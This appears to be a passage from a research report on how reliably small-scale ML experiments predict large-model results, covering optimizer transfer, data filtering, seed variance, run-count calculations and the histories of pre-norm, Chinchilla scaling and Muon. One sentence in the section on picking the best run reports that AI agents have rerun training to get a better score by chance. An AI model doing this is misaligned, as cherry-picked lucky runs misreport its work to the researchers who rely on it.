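Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a different result in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters. For larger models, they scaled the learning rate by maximal update parametrization and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these settings, Muon, Soap and a third matrix-based optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

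Muon's advantage quickly disappeared when its settings stayed the same as models grew. Scaling the settings by a rule that suits AdamW left less than a 1.1-fold advantage at the largest size. Such mistakes matter because a 2 percent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 percent difference in compute.

Part of the decline in the Stanford study could therefore come from tuning. Wen and colleagues used a formula to choose the settings for their largest models, and they checked it with a full search at that size only for AdamW. If the formula suited Muon less well, Muon's advantage would have looked smaller than it was. However, the advantage had already shrunk slightly at sizes where they had searched directly. Qiu and colleagues also used only 20 tokens per parameter in their main comparison, and neither study tested models above 1.4 billion parameters. The developers of Kimi K2, which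 has a trillion parameters, did choose a variant of Muon.

### Data filters and crossing curves

Filtering web text gives a clearer example of curves that cross. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) randomly sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of the sample. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text as needed, and measured loss on three other collections.

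A 15-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to catch up with the same model trained on four of the five filtered versions. From 330 million parameters upwards, training on the unfiltered text eventually gave better results than any of the five, and larger models reached that point earlier. Filtering removes text that a large model could still learn from, and cleaner text stops helping once the model has seen the same pages many times. Even adding pages with their words in random order to the sample eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model.

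A data filter chosen in small tests may still be right for every model that anyone trains in the next few years, even if unfiltered data eventually gives better results with more compute. Extrapolating from samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that an unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens could overtake one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 10,000 times the compute of a 10²⁶-FLOP run.

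### Gains that grow with compute

Techniques whose benefit grows with model size may account for most of the past progress in pretraining. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed to reach a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that reduction to particular innovations.

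The researchers first removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time, and most had a multiplier below 2. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Together, the switch to transformers and the later refinements gave a multiplier of 7.9. Multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

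Next, they trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and fitted a power law to the best results of each. The transformer's reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's as C^(−0.067). The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

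A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to 0.093, so the researchers treat the refinements made since then as a constant gain. If the difference is real, however, that gain would grow by about 10 percent with each tenfold increase in compute.

Correcting the balance between model size and training data also gave a gain that grew with scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as only C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann's team later found that the two should grow at about the same rate. The earlier rule was nearly as good near the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but became increasingly worse by comparison as models grew beyond them. Later work attributed the error partly to those small sizes, which makes it an example of small experiments leading to poor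 choices for large models.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all this to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of efficiency | Multiplier at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, under the 2020 allocation rule | 352 |
| Corrected split between parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Innovations treated as constant | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

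The first two rows account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations would have improved efficiency about 20-fold. Much of the seemingly steady progress from new ideas may therefore have come from a few old ones that became more valuable as compute budgets grew.

The total is much less certain than the general pattern. By the 6ND formula, the largest transformers in the study used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation spans a factor of more than 60,000 in compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, although the growing gains still account for most of the total. The researchers tuned only the learning rate at each size. A more thorough search might have found better settings for the LSTM, which has received far less tuning over the years than the transformer.

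*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) combined model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold but better recipes only 3.7-fold, which is consistent with recipe improvements yielding small gains at small scale. Neither figure necessarily applies at the frontier, since runs this small would miss most of any architecture gain that grows with scale and might exaggerate any data-selection gain that shrinks with it.

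The benefit of mixture-of-experts models may also change with size. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold advantage over dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group trained more than 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) and found that the advantage rose with compute as a power law. They predicted that one design would have a more than sevenfold advantage at 10²² FLOP. They then trained a model of that design, which used 0.85 billion parameters per token and matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. This confirms the size of the advantage near one compute budget, but the evidence that it grows comes from the smaller runs.

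In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research organisation Forethought concludes from such results that the 88 percent figure may be too low. A theoretical analysis, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), points the other way. It derives the same scaling exponents for mixture-of-experts models as for dense models when size is measured by the parameters active for each token, so adding experts would mainly change the constants.

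### How laboratories test at successive sizes

Developers rarely know in advance how a technique's benefit will change with model size, so they test promising ideas at several sizes. In a 2024 podcast interview, Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, described research as a cycle of having an idea, trying it at different scales and working out what went wrong. He said that some changes that help small models hurt large ones, and that for every smooth scaling curve in a published report, there are many others that flattened out.

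Testing in stages saves a lot of compute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab has 100 ideas and that each stage uses ten times as much compute per idea as the one before. The lab tests all 100 ideas with 1 unit of compute each, the best 30 with 10 units each, the best 10 with 100 and the best 3 with 1,000. The total is 4,400 units, compared with 100,000 for testing every idea at the largest size.

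This procedure catches benefits that fade as models grow but can miss benefits that increase. A team that follows Hugging Face's advice to discard any change that hurts a small model would discard a technique that starts out worse than the baseline but overtakes it at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such techniques may exist. To find them, a team has to keep testing some techniques that do worse on small models, long enough to see whether the gap narrows as model size increases.

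Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They described small experiments as standard practice, partly because these expose bugs before a large run. One said that some methods may work only on larger models, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This method works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

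In the more recent *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, head of pretraining at the Chinese developer MiniMax, explains why the company dropped a form of attention that uses less compute than full attention. In full attention, a transformer compares every token with all those before it, which takes a lot of compute for long texts. In small models, a hybrid of the two scored as well as full attention alone on the standard benchmarks. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information.

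The team designed a small-scale test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun could not say whether the test would still predict performance at larger sizes, or whether the hybrid had other hidden weaknesses, and M2 went back to full attention. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported that the company's next model would use a new form of attention that needs less compute.

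### Near-frontier tests or a few small sizes

MiniMax's experience supports the view that tests near the final scale are necessary. The small models lacked the ability that the hybrid damaged, so fitting a better curve to their benchmark scores would not have revealed the problem. Sun says optimization problems also often appear only at scale, such as the errors from low-precision arithmetic that the team encountered during reinforcement learning.

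Relying on smaller models is most justified when the effect shows up in the loss and the scaling exponents differ clearly. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, a generation older than the A100, and could already see the transformer's advantage growing with scale. Some small-scale findings also last. Developers still build on the transformer, which was introduced in 2017, when training runs were tiny by current standards.

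Forethought asked the researchers it interviewed to imagine that plentiful AI workers moved experiments to smaller sizes wherever possible. One expected the experimental part of a project to go 5 percent faster, and another expected it to go ten times as fast.

When the differences between techniques are modest, as they are between good optimizers, runs at a few small sizes give a reliable trend only if the sizes are far apart and the measurements are precise. In the invented example at the start, if the new method's measured loss is 0.01 too high in the smallest run and 0.01 too low in a run with ten times the compute, the fitted lines cross at about 12,000 times the starting compute instead of 169 times. If the second run uses 100 times the compute, the same errors put the crossing at about 640 times the starting compute.

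## Variation between identical runs and how many repeats a result needs

Changing only the random seed can shift the measured loss by 0.01. A researcher who sees a small gain with a new technique therefore has to work out whether the technique or chance produced it. Repeating the runs can show which, but it takes time and chips.

### Where the differences come from

The seed mainly affects the initial parameter values and the data order, and researchers disagree about which causes more variation. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, cite one earlier study that found a larger effect from the initial values and another that found the opposite. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured both effects on a language model with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each case.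 The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial values changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105, although five runs give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed a single weight by one bit, the smallest change the number format allows, and kept everything else the same. The finished models varied about as much as models trained with different seeds. The paper's explanation is that training amplifies any tiny difference, so a second source of randomness adds little further variation.

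Rounding in the hardware matters for the same reason. A computer rounds after nearly every addition, so the total depends slightly on the order in which it adds the numbers. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can check step by step, explains that a GPU may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and that different chips combine the parts in different orders. Fixing the seed therefore doesn't guarantee the same model on different hardware. Even a reproducible run shows only one of the results the method could have given.

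The other two sources affect the measurement. A test contains a limited sample of questions, and a model may happen to do better on these than on others of the same kind. If the model's answers or actions are partly random, its score can also vary between repeats of the same test.

### Separating the sources

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) separated these effects in XLand-MiniGrid, a small simulated world in which an agent has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained an LSTM, which has a memory, and a simpler network without one, using the same 30 seeds for both. Reveron-Fonseca tested every agent on the same 64 maps, then repeated the test three times with new random choices of action.

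The analysis treats each result as a sum of parts:

result = average + seed + map + (seed × map) + evaluation noise

The seed part is how much better or worse one training run is overall, and the map part is how easy a map is for every run. The combined part covers maps that suit one run more than another. Evaluation noise is what changes when the same agent plays the same map again. When every run faces the same maps, their general difficulty drops out of the comparison, and the variance of a run's score is

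V = σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × map) ÷ m + σ²(noise) ÷ (m × r)

where m is the number of maps and r the number of times the agent plays each one. For the network without memory, the three variances were 0.0032, 0.0184 and 0.1313. With 64 maps and one attempt at each, V is 0.0032 + 0.00029 + 0.00205 = 0.00554, a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points. Evaluation noise accounts for 37 percent of this variance, and more test attempts would reduce it. The seed accounts for 58 percent, and only more training runs can average that out.

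Whether to spend compute on more training runs or more tests per agent depends on the measure. To detect a true gap of 5 points in final success between the two kinds of agent, a researcher would need 43 pairs of runs with one test each, or 36 with three tests each, so extra testing helps little. Reveron-Fonseca also used a yes-or-no verdict, which counted an agent as having learned the task if it passed a threshold in two tests in a row. About 76 percent of the variance in this verdict was evaluation noise, and retesting the same saved agents changed it for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Detecting a 10-point gap takes 93 pairs of runs with the verdict, but only 11 with final success. Testing each agent three times reduces the 93 to 46. Retesting an agent took about a minute and training one took five or six, so a short pilot can show which kind of repeat to add.

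### Lucky seeds and better models

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained the same image classifier with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each run took 30 seconds. Accuracy averaged 90.02 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01 to 90.83 percent. Picard noted that computer vision researchers would widely regard a difference that large as significant, and concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

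Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks for each of several training lengths and split the CIFAR-10 test set in half to check whether networks that did better on one half also did better on the other. After 64 passes through the training data, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Knowing whether a network got one image wrong was almost no help in predicting whether it would get another wrong. If each image were an independent, biased coin flip, test accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149.

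Jordan estimated that the networks' true accuracy, on an unlimited supply of new images, had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, which makes its variance about 5 percent of the variance on the test set. The networks got different images right but were almost equally accurate overall, so keeping the one with the highest test score would gain almost nothing on new images. A larger test set would remove most of the apparent differences.

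Short training was an exception. After only four passes through the training data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points for measured accuracy and 0.52 for true accuracy, so most of the variation was real. The same was true when Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older language model whose fine-tuning is often unstable. Networks trained on photographs also differed more in true accuracy when tested on sketches. Language models often see most of their text only once or a few times, so Jordan's result for long training may not carry over to them.

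### Noise in language-model training

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to a language model that uses about 51 million parameters per token: mixture-of-experts layers, the Muon optimizer, a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with a running memory, extra normalization, and a gate on the output of attention. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations with two seeds each, for 32 runs in total. The effect of a change is the average loss of the combinations that include it minus the average loss of those that don't, so every run contributes to every comparison. Testing each change separately against a shared baseline would take 96 runs for the same precision, but Sengupta's design can't distinguish between some effects of several changes acting together.

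With only the first seed, Sengupta had no repeats and estimated noise from the spread of the 15 measured effects, assuming that most of the true effects were zero. This gave a standard error of 0.0102 nats for an effect. Each effect is the difference between two eight-run averages, so its standard error is half the standard deviation of a single run, which implied run noise of about 0.020 nats. The standard deviation measured from repeated runs was only 0.0036 nats. The first estimate was too high because many of the effects were real, so their spread was not all noise.

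Under the first estimate of the noise, only the experts, Muon and the hybrid had effects distinguishable from chance. Under the measured noise, extra normalization, which lowered the loss by 0.019 nats, and several interactions between changes were distinguishable too. The gate also lowered the loss by 0.019 nats when Sengupta added it alone to the baseline, in a single pair of runs. Averaged over the combinations, it raised the loss by 0.0018 nats, which is within the noise. The single-pair result was probably not due to chance, because the gain was nearly four times the standard deviation of a difference between two runs. The gate probably helps mainly when the other changes are absent.

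Noise differs a lot between experiments:

| Model | Training tokens | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sengupta, 51 million active parameters | 300 million | 0.0036 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute*, 300 million | 200 million | 0.0082 |
| Hu and colleagues, 360 million | 14 to 55 billion | 0.0004 to 0.0014 |

The last row comes from *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used three seeds per setting. The low figures suggest that longer training on fresh text makes the final loss more consistent, although the three studies also differ in other ways.

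A standard deviation can hide occasional failures. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), eight language-model runs differed only in their seed. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, but the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. A team that did only one run would have had a three-in-eight chance of getting a failure, and might then have abandoned a recipe that usually works.

Scores after fine-tuning can vary even more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek with three different seeds, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their tests. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. However, all three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed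 between 132 and 152 words, so one run would have been enough to show the change of language.

Even the direction of an effect can depend on the seed. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examined methods in which a model trains on its own answers. Training on the answer the model gave most often raised accuracy by 4.0 points with one seed but lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others.

### How many runs a comparison needs

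Suppose a team compares two methods, running each one n times. These groups of runs are the arms of the experiment. If σ is the standard deviation between identical runs and δ is the smallest gain worth detecting, each arm needs about

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² ÷ δ²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when the methods are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance, known as the power, of detecting a gain that really is as large as δ. The factor of 2 is there because both arms are noisy. With Sengupta's σ of 0.0036 nats, the rule gives:

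| Gain to detect, in nats | Runs per arm | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.005 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.0025 | 33 | 66 |
| 0.001 | 204 | 408 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs, but gains as small as 0.005 nats can still be worth having. The 360-million-parameter model that Hu and colleagues trained would have needed 6 percent more training to make up a difference of about that size.

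The rule treats σ as known, so one run per arm is enough for a large gain only if the team has already measured the noise in similar runs. A few repeats give a poor estimate of that noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Because n depends on σ², planning for the top of that interval requires about 145 times as many runs as planning for the bottom. Knopov and Shvai (2026) found in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that planning with a cautious upper estimate from a pilot greatly reduces the risk of doing too few runs. For benchmark scores, *Signal and Noise* showed that the fluctuation between a run's last checkpoints gives a first estimate of σ with little extra compute.

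Showing that two methods are equally good also takes repeats. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two ways to train an image model, based on two runs of each. The comparison used AUROC, the probability that the model correctly ranks a random pair of familiar and unfamiliar images. The averages differed by less than 0.006, but even if the methods were equally good, two runs of each would have had only about a 3 percent chance of establishing that the true difference was below 0.01. An 80 percent chance would have required 12 runs of each. Similarly, a team that tries an idea twice, sees no benefit and drops it may have ruled out only a large gain.

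### What pairing by seed saves

A team can use the same set of seeds for both methods, so that each pair of runs starts from the same parameters and sees the data in the same order. If a seed makes both losses unusually high, the effect cancels when the team subtracts one from the other. With a correlation ρ between the two methods' results across seeds, the rule becomes

n ≈ 15.7 × (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ δ²

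Using the same seeds for two methods halves the number of runs needed to compare them if their results have a correlation of 0.5, but saves nothing if the correlation is zero. Changing a single bit can alter a result as much as changing the seed, so the results of two different methods may be only weakly correlated even with the same seed.

The evidence that pairing runs by seed reduces noise is mixed. In one of Hu and colleagues' comparisons, the differences between paired runs had a standard deviation of 0.0011 nats, compared with the 0.0015 expected from independent runs. In another, the standard deviation was 0.0023, compared with an expected 0.0017. Three seeds are too few to tell whether pairing helped in either case. In Reveron-Fonseca's larger study, detecting a 10-point gap takes 11 pairs of runs, compared with 12 runs per arm under the unpaired rule, so pairing by seed barely reduced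 the number of runs needed. Pairing is still worth doing where the software allows it, because it adds no training time. Using the same test questions for both methods reduces noise more dependably, because it removes differences in the questions' general difficulty from the comparison.

### Picking the best run

If a researcher reports only the best of ten identical runs, the result will on average be 1.5σ better than the typical run. With 100 runs, it will be 2.5σ better. With Sengupta's noise, the best of ten would appear to improve the loss by 0.0055 nats, which is more than the real gain that takes 18 runs to detect.

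This can happen without intent to deceive. Picard points out that a researcher who keeps adjusting a model is also trying new random outcomes, even if none of the adjustments matters. Competing teams do the same with similar ideas, and reviewers prefer the papers with the highest scores. AI agents have also rerun training to get a better score by chance.

A team can correct for the winner's inflated lead by rerunning the winner and the baseline with new seeds and reporting only the new results. If the true differences between the candidates are as widely spread as the noise, the lead will shrink by about half on average.

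Choosing the best of several runs can still be reasonable if the goal is a good model rather than evidence about a method. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input, with 100 seeds for each design. Choosing the seed with the lowest loss on one set of data reduced the loss on a separate test set by 0.008 on average, although the median reduction was 0.003. The seed that performed best on the test set was often much better than the chosen one, but identifying it required the test results.

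### Errors that repeats don't remove

Running more seeds reduces random error but doesn't fix an unfair comparison. A team that tries ten settings for its new method and one for the baseline gives the new method the 1.5σ advantage from picking the best of ten results, plus any real benefit from better settings. The benefit from better settings can be much larger, as the Stanford optimizer study showed when it corrected AdamW's learning rate.

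Hu and colleagues found a less obvious case in the published code for two training methods, POET and Pion. The code stored the AdamW baseline's parameters in a 16-bit format. Switching to 32 bits lowered the baseline's loss by 0.08 to 0.15 nats. POET's advantage in short training fell from 0.031 to 0.009 nats, and AdamW did better in longer training. These changes are far larger than the noise between runs, so repeating the original comparison with more seeds would have increased confidence in the wrong answer.

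Bugs can have the same effect. During development, Sengupta found that some GPU code let the model use information from the next token, which it was supposed to predict. The loss became very low, and would have done so with every seed. Tests on narrower models had missed the bug.

### How often researchers repeat runs

Reporting habits differ between fields. In graph machine learning, which deals with data made up of nodes and the links between them, 36 percent of papers in 2017 gave standard deviations for a substantial part of their results. That share rose to about 80 percent in 2022 and has stayed there since, according to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026).

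Repeats are less common in language-model pretraining, where runs cost much more. Hu and colleagues used three seeds for nearly all their main comparisons, at up to 3.1 billion parameters. They call this unusual and cite two recent studies of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that made one run per method. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports single runs, which it describes as common practice because full repeats are often too expensive. Instead of repeating runs, it checks that the same trends appear across several model sizes and set-ups. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) repeats runs with three seeds, but only in one small setting.

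These compromises work best for large effects. An advantage that appears at four model sizes is unlikely to be luck, but a small one that appears at only some sizes could be noise or a real dependence on size. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, accepts a single seed for some measurements whose variation the researcher can bound from the run itself, but not for a small gain from a change in training.

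### What repeats do to turnaround time

By the 6ND formula, one of Sengupta's runs should take about four minutes on an H100 at the usual speed. Detecting a gain of 0.005 nats takes 18 runs, or 70 minutes on one chip. Running them in parallel on 18 chips could cut that to four minutes, but those chips couldn't test anything else in that time.

The choice is harder for larger experiments. The SmolLM3 team had enough eight-GPU machines to run 24 of its standard tests at once. With one run each, it could compare 23 changes with a baseline in a day and a half. If the baseline and each change needed nine runs, it could test only one change in that time, with six machines left over. Those 18 runs would take 27 days on a single machine.

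Nine runs is probably too many for a difference in loss at that size, because longer runs seem to be less noisy. Comparing benchmark scores can take more. At the 4.4-point standard deviation that Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated, detecting a 3-point gain would take 34 runs per arm. They calculated that a 90 percent chance of detecting even their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per arm, which was more than their budget allowed.

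## How long the field takes to learn whether a technique works

A team that repeats its experiment enough times can be confident of the result within days, but other researchers may disagree about it for years. They have to notice the claim, reproduce it with their own code and data, try it at the model sizes they care about, and decide whether the gain justifies changing a recipe that already works. Reaching agreement takes longer than the turnaround time of a single experiment because it involves many experiments by separate groups, and often long periods when nobody runs the one that would settle the question.

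Developers can also adopt a technique before anyone has measured its benefit reliably, or before anyone can explain it. Adoption, measurement and explanation came in a different order in each of three well-documented cases.

### Where normalization layers belong

A transformer is a stack of blocks that alternate between attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Each block computes a change, F(x), and adds it to its input x. A normalization layer can go after the addition (post-norm) or before the block (pre-norm):

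post-norm: output = Norm(x + F(x))

pre-norm: output = x + F(Norm(x))

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, which made training sensitive to the learning rate and its warmup. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a post-norm transformer to translate German into English. With a long learning-rate warmup, it scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, but without warmup it scored 8.45. With a short warmup, it scored 31 at one learning rate and less than 3 at twice that rate.

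In 2018 Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli moved the normalization in front of each block, an arrangement called pre-norm. In *Transformers without Tears*, Nguyen and Salazar (2019) found that pre-norm, together with some other changes, improved translation for five language pairs with little training data, but that pre-norm made the results worse on a much larger English–German dataset.

Xiong and colleagues then proved that a post-norm transformer has large gradients near its output at the start of training. Gradients determine how far each parameter moves, so a high learning rate at that stage destabilizes the model. Pre-norm avoids these large gradients, so the team could drop the warmup and reach comparable results in less time. A year later, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* that every current implementation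 had adopted pre-norm.

Even after about three years, researchers agreed mainly that pre-norm was easier to train. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) noted that post-norm usually gave better results when it trained successfully.

### Repeating the comparison with small models

In 2026 Lourie and colleagues tested whether small experiments could have answered the question. For post-norm they tried 511 random configurations at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million. For pre-norm they tried 128 at each size. They fitted scaling laws to the results from the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest.

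The 1,535 runs together used about as much compute as 4.6 runs of a billion-parameter model. Even the 134-million-parameter models take about two hours each on an H100. A team with 256 chips could finish the whole experiment within a day.

Post-norm was harder to tune than pre-norm at every size. As the models grew, good configurations became much more common for pre-norm but only slightly more common for post-norm, and many post-norm runs still ended at a distinctly worse loss. Pre-norm also had the better scaling law across the sizes tested.

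The extrapolation was ambiguous because it depended on whether the two designs have the same irreducible error. If they do, pre-norm stays ahead, but if each has its own, the fitted curves cross and post-norm overtakes it at sizes beyond those tested. The runs can't show which assumption is right, because small models provide little information about irreducible error. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it did better where the curves were most reliable, and because a design that is better in theory is little use if nobody can find good settings for it. They also knew the accepted answer beforehand, whereas researchers in 2018 with the same results might have argued about the crossing curves.

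That argument has resumed. Kim, Lee and colleagues wrote in *Peri-LN* (2025) that there was still no consensus on where best to place normalization. They found that the numbers passing between blocks in pre-norm models can grow very large during training, which a theory about the start of training doesn't cover. Normalizing both before and after each block limited this growth. At 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds per design, their design had a loss of 3.18, compared with 3.29 for pre-norm and 5.38 for post-norm.

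Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, instead repaired post-norm. In their simplified analysis, x and F(x) are about equally large, so normalizing their sum shrinks the gradient by a factor of √2 at each block. After 64 blocks, only one part in four billion would remain. Their design multiplies x by the number of blocks, L, before the addition, and the fraction that survives all the blocks becomes

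(L ÷ √(L² + 1))^L

For 64 blocks this is 0.99. With that change and an extra normalization inside each block, their models outperformed pre-norm models at every depth from 64 to 1,024 blocks. Pre-norm remains the usual choice, but *KiteNorm* (2026), another attempt to make post-norm stable at scale, appeared as recently as November.

### How to divide compute between model size and data

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues advised in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that developers with ten times the compute should make their models about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers trained several of the largest models of the next two years on roughly 300 billion tokens each, regardless of model size.

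The correction came in March 2022, when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and analysed them in three ways. All three indicated that model size and data should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each for ten times the compute. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, scoring over 7 points higher on MMLU.

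The standard scaling formula gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute the earlier advice used. The last column below divides the compute each model used by the compute a well-balanced model would need for the same loss, assuming the same training text. The constants come from a re-analysis by Epoch AI, as quoted in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024).

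| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute used ÷ compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.0 |

By this estimate, about half of Gopher's training compute was wasted. The oversized models also cost more to run for every user afterwards.

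Developers changed their approach quickly, but nobody explained the disagreement convincingly for another two years. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule was the cause. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, which made the losses measured partway through too high.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with more than 900 runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's procedure and then corrected it one step at a time. At each step they estimated the exponent a in the rule N ∝ C^a, which describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. On one collection of web text, the results were:

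| Procedure | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

Kaplan's own fit gave 0.88, which an adjustment for batch size reduced to the published 0.73. Hoffmann's team found about 0.50.

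The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. Leaving it out undercounts the computation by about 10 percent in the larger models tested, but by about 90 percent in the smallest. The warmup also distorted results most for small models, because it lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, while a model with 10 million parameters should train on only about 200 million tokens in total. Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann had suspected, had little effect.

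Pearce and Song put more weight on how parameters were counted. They used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan had studied, left out the embedding parameters as Kaplan had, and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. They found that tuning mattered little, whereas Porian and colleagues needed it to close the remaining gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the older explanation, attributing Kaplan's result to measurements taken early in unfinished runs.

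### How Muon reached large models

Muon spread much faster. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model to a fixed loss in the least time, began in May 2024 with a 45-minute run on eight H100s. The model initially had 124 million parameters. Muon first appeared in the third record, late that year. Anyone with eight H100s could use the published code to check the result in under an hour, and other contestants had a reason to do so because their own entries had to beat it.

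In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a much larger test. *MuonAll* (2025) recounts that Moonshot's researchers added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates for different parameters. They then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so training took roughly 10²³ FLOP, at least 10,000 times as much as a speedrun entry.

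In April, *Dion* (2025) examined whether Muon would be practical for a model with 405 billion parameters. Muon's extra calculations would in theory add only 0.5 percent to the compute, but the existing software repeated some of them on many chips. Within months, Moonshot had nevertheless used a variant of Muon for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and the developers of GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model, had also adopted Muon. Muon went from a contest entry to models of this size in less than a year.

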